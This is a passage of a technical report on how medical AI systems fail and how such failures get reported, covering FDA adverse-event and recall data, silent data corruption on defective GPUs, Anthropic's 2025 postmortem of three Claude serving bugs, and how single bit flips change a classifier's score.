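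Mistakes in using the devices made up 7% of the reports but were 4.2 times as likely as problems with the devices themselves to involve harm to patients (10 of 18 reports, compared with 33 of 248). These are proportions of reports, and people may be more likely to report a mistake in use when it has harmed someone.

The legal category of an event is a poor guide to its danger, as five of the use problems show. Consumers who were having heart attacks recorded their heartbeat with a home device, which reported a normal rhythm. The device detects irregular rhythms, but a heart attack can occur with a normal rhythm, and the device is labeled as unable to detect heart attacks. The manufacturer classed the events as use errors, and the device had not malfunctioned in either the legal or the engineering sense. But one of the five consumers, who had a completely blocked artery, put off seeking emergency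 care because of the result.

Babic and colleagues later assembled a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a pool of 823 AI devices. Reporters had coded 91% of the reports as malfunctions, compared with 77% for devices without AI. Most of the AI devices had no reports, and two products accounted for 594 of the 943: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor for home use. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, against about 85% for devices without AI. Their own breakdown by device type does not support the 98% figure, since the four largest types together have 776 reports, or 82%. The 98% may come from a different count. The totals mostly reflect a few products, so they are very weak evidence about medical AI in general.

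The code for malfunction also covers very different events. Most reports on the microbe system describe a misidentified organism, and many of these errors seem to come from gaps in the library of known profiles it compares samples with. An organism missing from the library is like a faint tumour missing from A's training images. Some of the glucose monitor's "malfunctions" were user mistakes, such as one customer's use of expired test strips. Two reports were coded as deaths, but according to the reports themselves, the deaths had no established link to the device. The 91% therefore does not show how often something broke inside a running system.

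Adverse-event reports often don't show whether the AI played any part. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviews 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. The reviewers judged 108 (25%) to be potentially related to the AI and found too little information to decide about another 148. If all the undecided reports involved the AI, the share would be 60%.

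### A false negative from a coronary scan

One of the 266 reports at first appears to describe a momentary fault in software that estimates fractional flow reserve, the blood pressure beyond a narrowing in a coronary artery divided by the pressure before it. A value of 1 means that the narrowing causes no drop in pressure, and doctors commonly take 0.80 or less as a sign that it restricts blood flow. A neural network extracts the shape of the arteries from a CT scan, and a physical model of blood flow then calculates the pressures.

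The patient had just had a heart attack involving two arteries. The first analysis gave values of 0.83 and 0.92, which suggested no important restriction in either artery. A second analysis gave one value below 0.50 and one of 0.74, both on the other side of the threshold. After further tests, doctors performed an emergency procedure to open the blockage. The report does not record whether the first result affected the patient's care.

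If both analyses used the same scan, at least one was wrong, because an artery cannot have a true value of both 0.83 and less than 0.50 at the same moment. The emergency procedure suggests that the second result was closer to the truth. Software of this kind normally gives the same result for the same images, version, settings and manual corrections, so either one of these changed between the two analyses or the machine processed them differently.

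| Possible cause | How an investigator could test it |
|---|---|
| A person made a mistake while preparing or correcting the artery model | Compare the saved artery models from the two analyses |
| The manufacturer updated the software between the analyses | Compare the version numbers |
| The second analysis used other images | Compare the input files |
| A momentary fault corrupted the first calculation | Repeat the first analysis with identical files, version and corrections, and see whether 0.83 and 0.92 return |

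The last test works because a momentary fault would probably be gone by the repeat, while the other causes would give the same wrong values again. The published account contains none of these comparisons. The researchers who sorted the 266 reports classified the case as an algorithm error, but they had only the report to work from and say they could not determine the root cause of any event.

Babic and colleagues describe a similar case from January 2019. A patient received a negative result from a coronary flow analysis by the company HeartFlow, then later developed severe chest pain, and the result turned out to be a false negative. HeartFlow investigated and attributed it to an analyst's mistake, not to the software. The two accounts may concern the same patient, though nothing in them establishes this. If they do, the "algorithm error" was a human one. Even if they don't, the HeartFlow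 case shows how misleading such a category can be, because a person caused a false negative that a reader would naturally have blamed on the program. HeartFlow had an interest in that finding, however, and no outside body appears to have checked it.

### Recalls

A recall is stronger evidence than a report, because the manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. A recall does not always take the device off the market, and for software it often means an update. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* treats US recalls as roughly equivalent to what British and European regulators call field safety corrective actions.

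Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) by the end of August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 60 recalled devices out of 950 as of three months after that date, with 182 recall events. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single defect could produce several. A spokesperson for the US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" that study's numbers.

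Of the 182 recall events in Lee and colleagues' count, manufacturers attributed 109 to diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 took place within a year of clearance. A recall that early suggests the defect was there from the start, since wear and slow changes in the patient population would take longer to show. The recall notices describe one program that could bring up a different patient when a doctor compared scans, and others that could flip an image left to right. These are plainly malfunctions in the engineering sense. One manufacturer also recalled its software for low sensitivity, the same problem detector A has, because it was delaying diagnosis and treatment.

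Both groups also looked for warning signs. Ren and colleagues found recalls among 2.6% of the devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. In their statistical model, devices with reported usage problems, meaning use the manufacturer had not expected, had about 3.3 times the hazard of recall. The 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71, which narrowly includes 1, the value for no link. Ren and colleagues had set a lenient standard of evidence, an 80% probability that the hazard was higher.

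Of the 43 recalled devices in the same data, 22 had no matching adverse-event report in MAUDE, the US database, and no matching safety notice from the 18 European countries searched. Matching by product name probably missed some reports and notices, and manufacturers can find defects in their own tests before a customer complains. Even so, a hospital that watched only these databases would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

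### Why reports give no fault rate

To turn reports into a failure rate, one needs to know how many times people used the device, and MAUDE does not record this. It is also necessary to know how many failures somebody noticed and how many of those they reported. If N is the number of uses, p the probability of failure per use, d the share of failures that people detect and r the share of detected failures that they report, the expected number of reports is

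R = N × p × d × r.

The adverse-event database shows how many reports a program has, but not how often it was used or how often it failed. Suppose one program fails once in 100,000 uses and hospitals use it 10 million times, while a second program fails once in 1,000 uses and hospitals use it 100,000 times. Each fails about 100 times. If staff notice half the failures and report half of those, each program will have about 25 reports, although the second is 100 times as likely to fail on any given use.

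The detected share d is especially problematic for momentary faults. A scanner arm that moves by itself is hard to overlook, but a corrupted score that leads to "no finding" looks the same as a correct negative result, and the fault may leave nothing behind for an engineer to find. If people recognised one such failure in 1,000, 100 failures would produce an average of 0.1 reports, even if staff reported every failure they recognised. The scarcity of MAUDE reports about flipped bits is therefore consistent with flipped bits being extremely rare, but also with their going unnoticed.

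The reported share r also varies. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives three reasons why device events go unreported: staff do not connect the event with the device, do not know how to report it, or work where reporting is not customary. Companies that report conscientiously may look worse than careless ones, and Babic and colleagues warn that this could explain why two products dominate their data. By contrast, a remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. The FDA also lets some manufacturers submit certain malfunctions as grouped summaries, so one entry can cover several events.

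Comparing a product with its own past presents the same difficulty. The makers of TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, added machine learning to it in 2021. By then, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury over about three years, according to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Interpreting any later increase would require accounting for the number of operations and the chance that publicity about AI might have made surgeons more likely to report problems.

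Investigators can give a rate when they count uses. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, or 7.8%. This rate covers harmful output from any cause, and to find it, reviewers had to read the records of encounters in which nobody had complained.

### Why gradual decline goes unreported

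Suppose A's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% over two years because the hospital has bought a new scanner. If the hospital sees 60 patients with tumours a year, the number missed each year rises from about 6 to about 12. Looked at alone, each miss could be one of the expected 10%. No radiologist is likely to see enough of them to notice a change, and some will go undiscovered for years.

Babic and colleagues conclude that the FDA's system has no means of reporting such changes, since a shift in the patients or in the disease is not itself an adverse event. Afdideh and colleagues also write that gradual degradation is not reportable. This is convincing as a description of practice, but it may overstate what the rule excludes. A device that no longer reaches its labelled sensitivity fails to meet a performance specification, which is a malfunction by definition. If further missed tumours would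 be likely to cause serious injury, the manufacturer arguably has to report the malfunction. The Code of Federal Regulations mentions trend analysis as one way a manufacturer may become aware that reportable events call for urgent action.

The larger obstacle is that someone has to measure the decline first. The reporting rule governs what manufacturers do with information they have, but does not require hospitals to compare the program's answers with later diagnoses. A vague label makes a decline harder to establish, because a device with no stated sensitivity has no figure to fall below. Doctors who find a program unhelpful may stop looking at its output, and Babic and colleagues point out that this gives nobody a reason to file a report.

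Europe's wider definition has not yet produced a better public record. Ong, Kale and colleagues reported in February 2026, in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, that the incident section of the EU's shared database was still not in operation, which left each country with its own records. They also found that most of the databases they examined worldwide do not mark which devices use AI, so researchers have to identify the products by other means before they can search for incidents.

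### Proposed reforms

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA updates every three months, in addition to reports of single events. The updates would describe any substantial change in a device's training data or conditions of use. Manufacturers would also test whether similar patients get similar results and whether accuracy differs between groups. Babic and colleagues accept that manufacturers often do not know when their customers' patients have changed. "Substantial" is also open to interpretation, and a company that found no problems because it did not look for them would still submit a reassuring update.

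They also suggest an independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report, to exclude cases in which the device played no part. This would make the database cleaner but delay reports. An early warning system needs reports of events whose cause is still uncertain, so it might be better to file at once and correct the entry after the investigation. Their support for labels that show on whom a device was tested, like nutrition labels on food, is easier to accept. As they acknowledge, a label cannot show that performance has declined, but it would give a hospital a figure to check the device's performance against.

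Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA either require prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, or issue clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. They propose this because they found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. A critic could answer that most devices have never been recalled, and that an expiry date could take a useful program off the market because its small manufacturer could not pay for a study. The association also does not prove that validation prevents recalls, since companies that run trials may build better software. The case for temporary clearance seems strongest where a missed diagnosis would be fatal and no doctor reads the same image.

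A different change is needed to supply the missing denominator. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend that hospitals and developers track harm and near misses per exposure and record which software version was running. Counting exposures should be easy for many programs, because the server can count its own analyses. These counts would supply N in the formula above but not d, so silent failures would stay hidden. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also concede that there is little evidence so far that this kind of governance reduces patient harm.

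The FDA now lets a manufacturer modify a device without a new submission if the modification follows a predetermined change control plan that the agency has approved. The plan, for which the FDA published guidance in August 2025, describes future modifications and the tests they must pass. This could shorten the time between discovering a blind spot and retraining the model. Afdideh and colleagues object that neither the US nor the EU framework specifies which measurements should trigger an update or how far performance may fall before somebody has to act.

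### General chatbots

The US reporting duties described above apply only to medical devices, and whether a product is one depends largely on its maker's intended use. A developer that offers a chatbot for general information, and does not market it for diagnosis or treatment, will normally say that it is not a device. On that view, if the chatbot tells a man with crushing chest pain to rest, neither the developer nor a hospital that later learns of the event has a duty to report it to the FDA. That would change if the FDA decided that a particular health feature was a device. In its discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA asks how to regulate generative AI devices, but the paper does not create a duty to report.

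General AI laws fill only part of the gap. California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but the term covers events such as loss of control over a model or a catastrophe with dozens of victims, so bad advice to one patient would not normally qualify. The EU's AI Act goes further. Companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk, including the developers of the largest language models, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health.

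The EU duty is worded broadly enough to cover fatal medical advice even if no one has determined whether a fault or a weakness of the model produced it. Its weak point is again the share of cases that are detected. The developer sees the conversation but rarely learns what happened to the patient, and the doctor who treats the patient may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

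## Occasional faults in a running model

Adverse-event reports contain little about momentary faults. Better evidence comes from companies that run AI models on thousands of chips and can repeat a calculation to see whether the result changes. Most of the corrupted results they traced came from worn or defective chips that went wrong repeatedly, rather than from the brief malfunction usually pictured, in which a stray particle flips a bit and the machine then recovers. A software problem caused one well-documented episode in which a chatbot gave worse answers for weeks.

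### How long a fault lasts and whether it recurs

Engineers classify faults by persistence. A transient fault appears briefly and then disappears, a permanent fault remains until someone repairs it, and an intermittent fault comes and goes. A cracked solder joint can cause intermittent faults because the crack is always there but may break the connection only when the server is hot.

A brief fault can affect many later answers. Suppose radiation flips one bit in the server that classifies chest X-rays. If the bit is part of a running total, the program discards the total after that X-ray, so only one answer is at risk. If the bit is part of a stored weight, the program uses the wrong weight for every later X-ray until somebody reloads the model. The number of answers the fault can spoil, the *m* in the earlier formula for failure on demand, may therefore be one or many thousands.

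Avižienis and colleagues also call a fault solid, or hard, if the conditions that activate it are reproducible, and elusive, or soft, if they are not.

| What goes wrong | How long the cause is present | Does the wrong answer return if staff rerun the same case? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation changes a number during a calculation | An instant | Almost certainly not |
| Radiation changes a stored weight | An instant, though the wrong weight remains | Often, until the model reloads |
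| A worn circuit sometimes multiplies wrongly | Until somebody replaces the chip | Sometimes |
| A bug acts only when two scans arrive almost together | Until somebody corrects the program | Rarely |
| A program misreads one laboratory's units | Until somebody corrects the program | Every time |

According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the bugs that remain in large, complex programs are elusive because they depend on rare combinations of the program's internal state and the requests it receives. If a bug needs two scans to arrive within a millisecond of each other while memory is nearly full, rerunning one of the scans will not recreate those conditions. The radiologist sees a wrong answer without warning and then a right one on the second attempt, just as with a transient hardware fault. For this reason, Avižienis and colleagues group elusive bugs and transient physical faults together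 as intermittent faults.

Experts with full access to the machines also confuse hardware faults with programming mistakes. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which the model's measured prediction error suddenly jumped. Engineers restarted the job from the same saved state until they had ten runs. The error jumped in the first two runs but not in the third and fourth, then jumped again in several later runs, at different points each time. A programming mistake would usually appear at the same step in every run, so the engineers suspected the hardware and eventually confirmed a defective chip. In other cases, engineers spent days or weeks looking for a software bug that did not exist.

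Conversely, a software bug can look like a faulty chip. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports such a case at the same company, where a bug in the training software set off an alarm by writing data outside the memory reserved for it.

A sensible first test for detector B, which loses a slice in one run out of ten, is to run it on a second server with the same software version. If slices disappear only on the first server, the cause is probably something about that machine. If they disappear on both, the cause is more likely the program. The test needs many runs on each server, because with a fault rate of one in ten there is still a 35% chance that ten runs will all be clean.

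### Radiation, wear and the limits of memory protection

Large AI models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, which perform many multiplications at once. Radiation can disturb these chips, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes silent errors from transient faults as comparatively rare at ground level. Manufacturing defects and ageing are the other main hardware causes of such errors. Both are more of a concern in large data centres because of heat, heavy workloads and the number of chips.

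Error-correcting codes protect memory by storing a few extra bits with each piece of data. The common version corrects one wrong bit and detects two. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that three or more flipped bits can escape detection, and that the code cannot catch a mistake made during a calculation. If a processor multiplies 3 by 4 and stores 13, the code preserves the 13. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *TrainSDC* that a calculation error may also leave nothing to inspect, because the next run of the calculation does not retain the corrupted value.

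Protected memory can also fail. Lei and colleagues found a GPU on which one bit of a stored number changed after the program saved it and before the program read it back. The memory's error-correcting code should have corrected a single flipped bit but did not, which suggests that the protection itself had failed.

Small medical devices may be less well protected than data centres. Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, note that devices that run models close to the user, such as wearable health monitors, often work in harsh conditions and lack the memory, computing power and energy for resource-intensive safeguards. Manufacturing differences between chips, memory errors and the surrounding environment can therefore make them unreliable even without an attack.

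### Processors that compute wrongly without an alarm

Silent data corruption is a wrong result that triggers no alarm. Google engineers described processors that cause it in *Cores that don't count* (2021), still a standard reference. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), a paper on AI agents for biomedical research, lists it first among its references, and the paper's developers also offer a public tool for finding numerical anomalies on GPUs. Meta published its own report in 2021. According to a later summary of Meta's work in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), silent corruption affected about 1 in 1,000 machines in the company's fleet.

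ZenML's *LLMOps database* also gives one fault per thousand devices and contrasts it with a historical rate of one per million for errors caused by cosmic rays. If both figures are right, defective chips are a far larger problem than radiation. But one summary counts machines and the other devices, and neither gives the period over which the faults appeared. The figures are best read as a rough share of hardware with a defect, not as a measure of how often a calculation goes wrong.

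Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before the chips entered service. Another quarter appeared within two months, a tenth within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. Once a chip began making mistakes, it usually made more over time. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the circuits' electrical resistance. A hospital that tests a server thoroughly on delivery would therefore miss many of the chips that later go wrong.

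The mistakes depend heavily on the numbers in the calculation. Some of the 23 chips failed only with values in certain ranges, only in one number format or only in one type of operation. Lei and colleagues traced one defect to the matrix-multiplication circuits of a single execution unit, number 94, whose ordinary arithmetic circuits gave correct results for the same inputs. Such a defect in a hospital's server could corrupt the results for only certain X-rays. The server would then seem to have a blind spot like detector A's until somebody ran the same X-rays on another machine.

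A fault may not recur even when the input that triggered it is repeated. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on one defective GPU under identical settings, and only one run differed from the rest. They then repeated the multiplication that caused the difference about 920,000 times. When the chip made an error, it returned a number close to zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

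Standard warning signs are of little help in finding defective chips. Zheng and colleagues found no useful difference between defective and healthy chips in temperature, clock speed or number of memory errors. When they added detailed monitoring to the software, the error rate of two defective chips fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing of the calculations.

### Rates in training and in answering users

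The best-measured rates come from training, where thousands of chips work on one model for weeks. Lei and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance and confirmed 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs. Three of these caused a visible training failure. Meta reported six incidents during a 54-day run, according to Altenbernd and colleagues, and Google had disruptions of this kind every one to two weeks while training its Gemini models.

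These figures agree surprisingly well. ByteDance had about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Meta's run used about 16,000 GPUs for 54 days, or roughly 21 million GPU-hours, which gives one incident per 3.5 million. At ByteDance's rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, while a single GPU would average one every 220 years.

The average of 220 years is misleading for any one chip, because the incidents were concentrated on a few. ByteDance removed faulty GPUs as it found them, and the number of incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the monitoring period to five in the second. Every detected incident recurred on the same chip, seconds to days later. One GPU passed all its tests after a restart, but the same memory fault returned a month later. Lei and colleagues conclude that persistent defects cause most silent corruption. That is probably right,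 although part of their system checked only a sample of the calculations, and sampling is more likely to miss a single flipped bit than a chip that errs repeatedly.

Silent corruption affects more than one maker's chips. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) lists it among the new causes of failure that Meta's engineers had to resolve when they began training on AMD hardware.

None of these rates can be applied directly to the answers that patients receive. During training, the chips constantly exchange results, so one wrong number can spread to all of them and end up in the finished weights. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tested this on defective machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. According to Altenbernd and colleagues' summary, the corruption could steer a model towards different final weights. Every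 copy of that model would then have the altered weights, even on perfect hardware. When a model answers a question, it uses far fewer chips for only a few seconds, and a corrupted intermediate value normally disappears when the conversation ends.

Training engineers can also repeat a calculation and compare the results bit by bit. A company that answers millions of different questions usually has no second result to compare with, so it may not notice the corruption. In *Silent errors in large scale LLM training*, a talk at the engineering conference @Scale, the chip maker NVIDIA described the effect of silent errors on large-scale training and on answering users as "poorly understood".

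A rough calculation shows how wide the uncertainty is. Let *f* be the share of servers with a defective chip and *q* the probability that such a server corrupts a calculation while producing an answer. The share of answers affected is then

f × q.

Meta's figure for *f* is 1 in 1,000. The only guide to *q* here is the replay rate that Zheng and colleagues measured on training work, which ranged from 100% for the worst chips to one in 100 million for the best. Multiplying *f* by *q* gives a range from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 100 billion. The share of wrong answers would be lower, because many of the corrupted calculations would not change the advice.

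The average across a fleet hardly matters to a hospital with one server, because that server either has a defective chip or does not. If it does, *q* is the hospital's own rate and will probably rise as the chip ages.

### Damaged and incomplete inputs

A sound model on sound hardware can still make errors if its input data are damaged. Avižienis and colleagues list noisy input lines and power surges as external faults that can affect a computer. In medical software, such faults include a loose electrode that adds noise to a heart recording, a network that drops part of a scan, and a disk that returns altered data.

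Storage has improved but has never been perfect. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 2008 study by the storage company NetApp that covered 1.53 million disk drives over 41 months. In more than 400,000 cases, data no longer matched its checksum, a short number computed from the data to reveal later changes. The disk controllers missed about 30,000 of these cases, which were found only during a background sweep of the disks. These could have included a scan archived for a year.

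Some damaged inputs look plausible. Suppose a laboratory reports a patient's blood glucose as 20 mmol/L, which is very high, but the unit gets lost on the way and the program reads the value as 20 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. The program would advise sugar for a patient who may need insulin, and a check for impossible values might not catch the error, since both levels occur in real patients. If only one of the hospital's laboratories uses mmol/L, staff will see an occasional error, although the fault is solid and recurs with every result from that laboratory.

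Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If a patient's record is too long, the software around the model may cut off the oldest pages, including the one that mentions a penicillin allergy. The model might then recommend penicillin, which would be correct given the record it received. As with detector B's lost slice, losing the pages is a malfunction only if the developers did not intend it. A second attempt would probably recover pages lost to a broken network connection, but if the developers chose to drop old pages, the allergy will be missing every time.

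### Three bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs worsened some of the answers from Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the bugs in unusual detail. It does not mention health advice or harm to patients, but the same kinds of bug could affect answers to medical questions as easily as any others.

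The first bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to one version of the model, Sonnet 4, went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own service by 16 September. The share of misdirected requests was much smaller on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's.

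Misrouting was also "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, follow-up questions were likely to go there too. If each of ten questions had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, about 7.7% of users would be affected at least once, most of them only once. With perfectly sticky routing, only 0.8% of users would be affected, but all ten of their answers would be at risk. Asking the same question again would therefore do little to check the first answer.

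The second bug disrupted how the models chose words. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that rarely fit, so a few people who asked questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by this bug or by the third.

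The third bug began with a repair. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software then picks one of the more likely tokens at random. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, which are more precise, so the steps could rank different tokens first. The 16-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits, so probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.4010 are equal in that format, but at 32 bits the second is larger.

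Anthropic added a workaround in December. In late August 2025 it rewrote this part of the software to remove the disagreement, and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the compiler for Google's chips. The bug affected a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together). Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after complaints consistent with the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, since its engineers could not reproduce the problem on that model.

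This compiler bug is almost a textbook case of an elusive fault. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug's behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Monitoring had similarly changed the error rates of ByteDance's defective chips.

Anthropic normally checks changes with standard test questions, safety evaluations and a trial release to a small group of users. It says these checks missed the problem for several reasons. The tests did not detect the faults users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. The three bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

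Anthropic adds that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Noise can hide a small drop in accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 80% right. The score varies by about 1.3 percentage points from chance alone, while a bug that completely spoiled 0.8% of answers would lower it by 0.6 points. To have an 80% chance of noticing that drop, the company would need about 60,000 questions both before and after the change. Even with that many questions, a test that bypassed the part of the system that distributes requests would not detect a routing bug. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality tests continuously on the live service.

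Users were the first to notice the faults and began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only near the end of the month. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records that the company had identified the causes and deployed countermeasures by 12 September. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that the company had previously reported bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

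### Variation that the designers intended

Claude's users would have received varying answers even without the bugs, because the model is designed to pick tokens at random. Suppose a man describes crushing chest pain, and a model gives a probability of 0.90 to a first word that leads to "Call an ambulance" and 0.10 to one that leads to "Rest for an hour". Even if the software works perfectly, one such patient in ten will receive the dangerous advice to rest. If a bug drops the most likely token, every patient whose request it affects will receive that advice. Someone who sees a single answer telling a patient to rest therefore cannot tell whether a bug caused it.

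Developers can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software should always choose the most likely token, so it would tell the man to call an ambulance every time. But if the most likely token leads to bad advice, every patient who asks the same question will receive it.

Even at a temperature of zero, rounding can change an answer. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums into parts that it adds in parallel, and the way it splits them can depend on how many users' requests it is processing together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model selects,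 and the rest of the answer may then differ too. The same patient could therefore receive different advice at a busy hour and at a quiet one, even though no component is defective.

Zheng and colleagues measured how easily rounding hides real faults in training. Running the same job on a different number of healthy GPUs changed the results more than a defective GPU did. When they fixed the order of the calculations, healthy chips gave identical results down to the last bit, and training slowed by less than 0.01%. The slowdown may well be greater for a chatbot, because the number of users changes from moment to moment.

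Whether a given variation counts as incorrect depends on the standard that somebody applies.

| Standard for correct service | Same advice in different words | One patient told to call an ambulance, another with the same symptoms told to rest | A worn chip changes an X-ray score from 0.81 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical bits when engineers replay the calculation (Zheng and colleagues) | Correct if the random choices replay exactly | Correct on the same condition | Incorrect |
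| Equal quality on every hardware platform (Anthropic) | Correct | Correct if equally common on every platform | Probably correct |
| The system's intended function (Avižienis and colleagues) | Correct | The advice to rest is a failure | Depends on who uses the score |
| US device law, where it applies | No malfunction | Depends on the label and the intended use | Malfunction if the specifications do not allow a difference of 0.01 |

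The bit-by-bit standard is useful for finding defective chips but far too strict for judging advice, since even a harmless change from 0.81 to 0.80 fails it. Dangerous advice also passes if the machine reproduces it exactly. Equal quality is closer to what patients need, though a model could meet that standard by being equally bad everywhere. Judging by function fits the chest-pain case best. The advice to rest is a failure because the system's purpose is to give sound advice, but it is not a malfunction in the sense used in this report, because the software picked a token as its designers intended. Developers can address the failure by retraining the model or changing the temperature, but replacing the server would not help.

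Rounding is harder to classify. Most designers accept small differences in the last digits in exchange for speed, so an answer that changes for this reason is usually not a malfunction. The token that disappeared in December 2024 is a less clear case. Anthropic later concluded that the compiler had behaved as its settings allowed when it mixed the two levels of precision. Each part worked as specified, but nobody had intended the software to drop the token it was supposed to favour.

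An investigator can separate designed randomness from a fault if the service keeps the right records. Computers normally produce "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same choices again. Zheng and colleagues use this to make the randomness in training repeatable. If a chatbot's operator stored the seed, the software version and the full input with each answer, and fixed the order of the calculations, an engineer could replay the conversation with the man who had chest pain. If the replay on healthy hardware gave the same advice to rest, the advice would have come from the model and its settings, whereas a different answer would probably mean that the machine had malfunctioned on the day he asked.

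## How an internal fault changes the advice

A single wrong number from a faulty chip usually does not change the advice, because a model performs billions of multiplications to answer a question and most single errors have little effect on the result. Whether an error changes the advice depends on which bit is wrong, where in the calculation it occurs, and how close the patient's case was to the threshold between one recommendation and another.

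### One flipped bit in a weight of 0.5

Many programs store each weight in 32-bit floating point, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign *s*, eight bits hold the exponent *e*, and 23 bits hold the fraction *f*. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(e − 127).

A weight of 0.5 has s = 0, f = 0 and e = 126, which is 01111110 in binary.

Suppose this weight belongs to the last step of the chest X-ray classifier described earlier, which scores a collapsed lung at 0.81 and sends an alert for any score above 0.50. This step adds up its weighted inputs to get a total *z* and converts it into a score with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A total of 1.45 gives the score of 0.81, and any total above 0 sends an alert. The weight multiplies an input of 1.2 (another invented number), so it normally adds 0.6 to the total.

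| Flipped bit | New weight | New total | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.81 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 1.45 | 0.81 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 2.0 × 10^38 | 1.00 |

None of these flips stops the alert for this patient, because the correct total is 1.45 above the threshold and even the sign flip removes only 1.2. Another patient with the same input but a correct score of 0.70 has a total of 0.85. The sign flip would lower that total to −0.35 and the score to 0.41, so the radiologist would get no alert.

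The flip in the highest exponent bit causes the opposite mistake, a false alarm. Any healthy patient whose input is noticeably above zero would get a score of 1.00 until somebody reloaded the weight. None of the flips affects the score of a patient whose input is exactly zero, because the program multiplies the wrong weight by zero.

### Why the number format matters

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. According to Xia and colleagues, changing exponent bit *j* (counting from 0 at the lowest) from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2^(2^j), and changing it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. For the highest of eight exponent bits, *j* is 7 and the factor is 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

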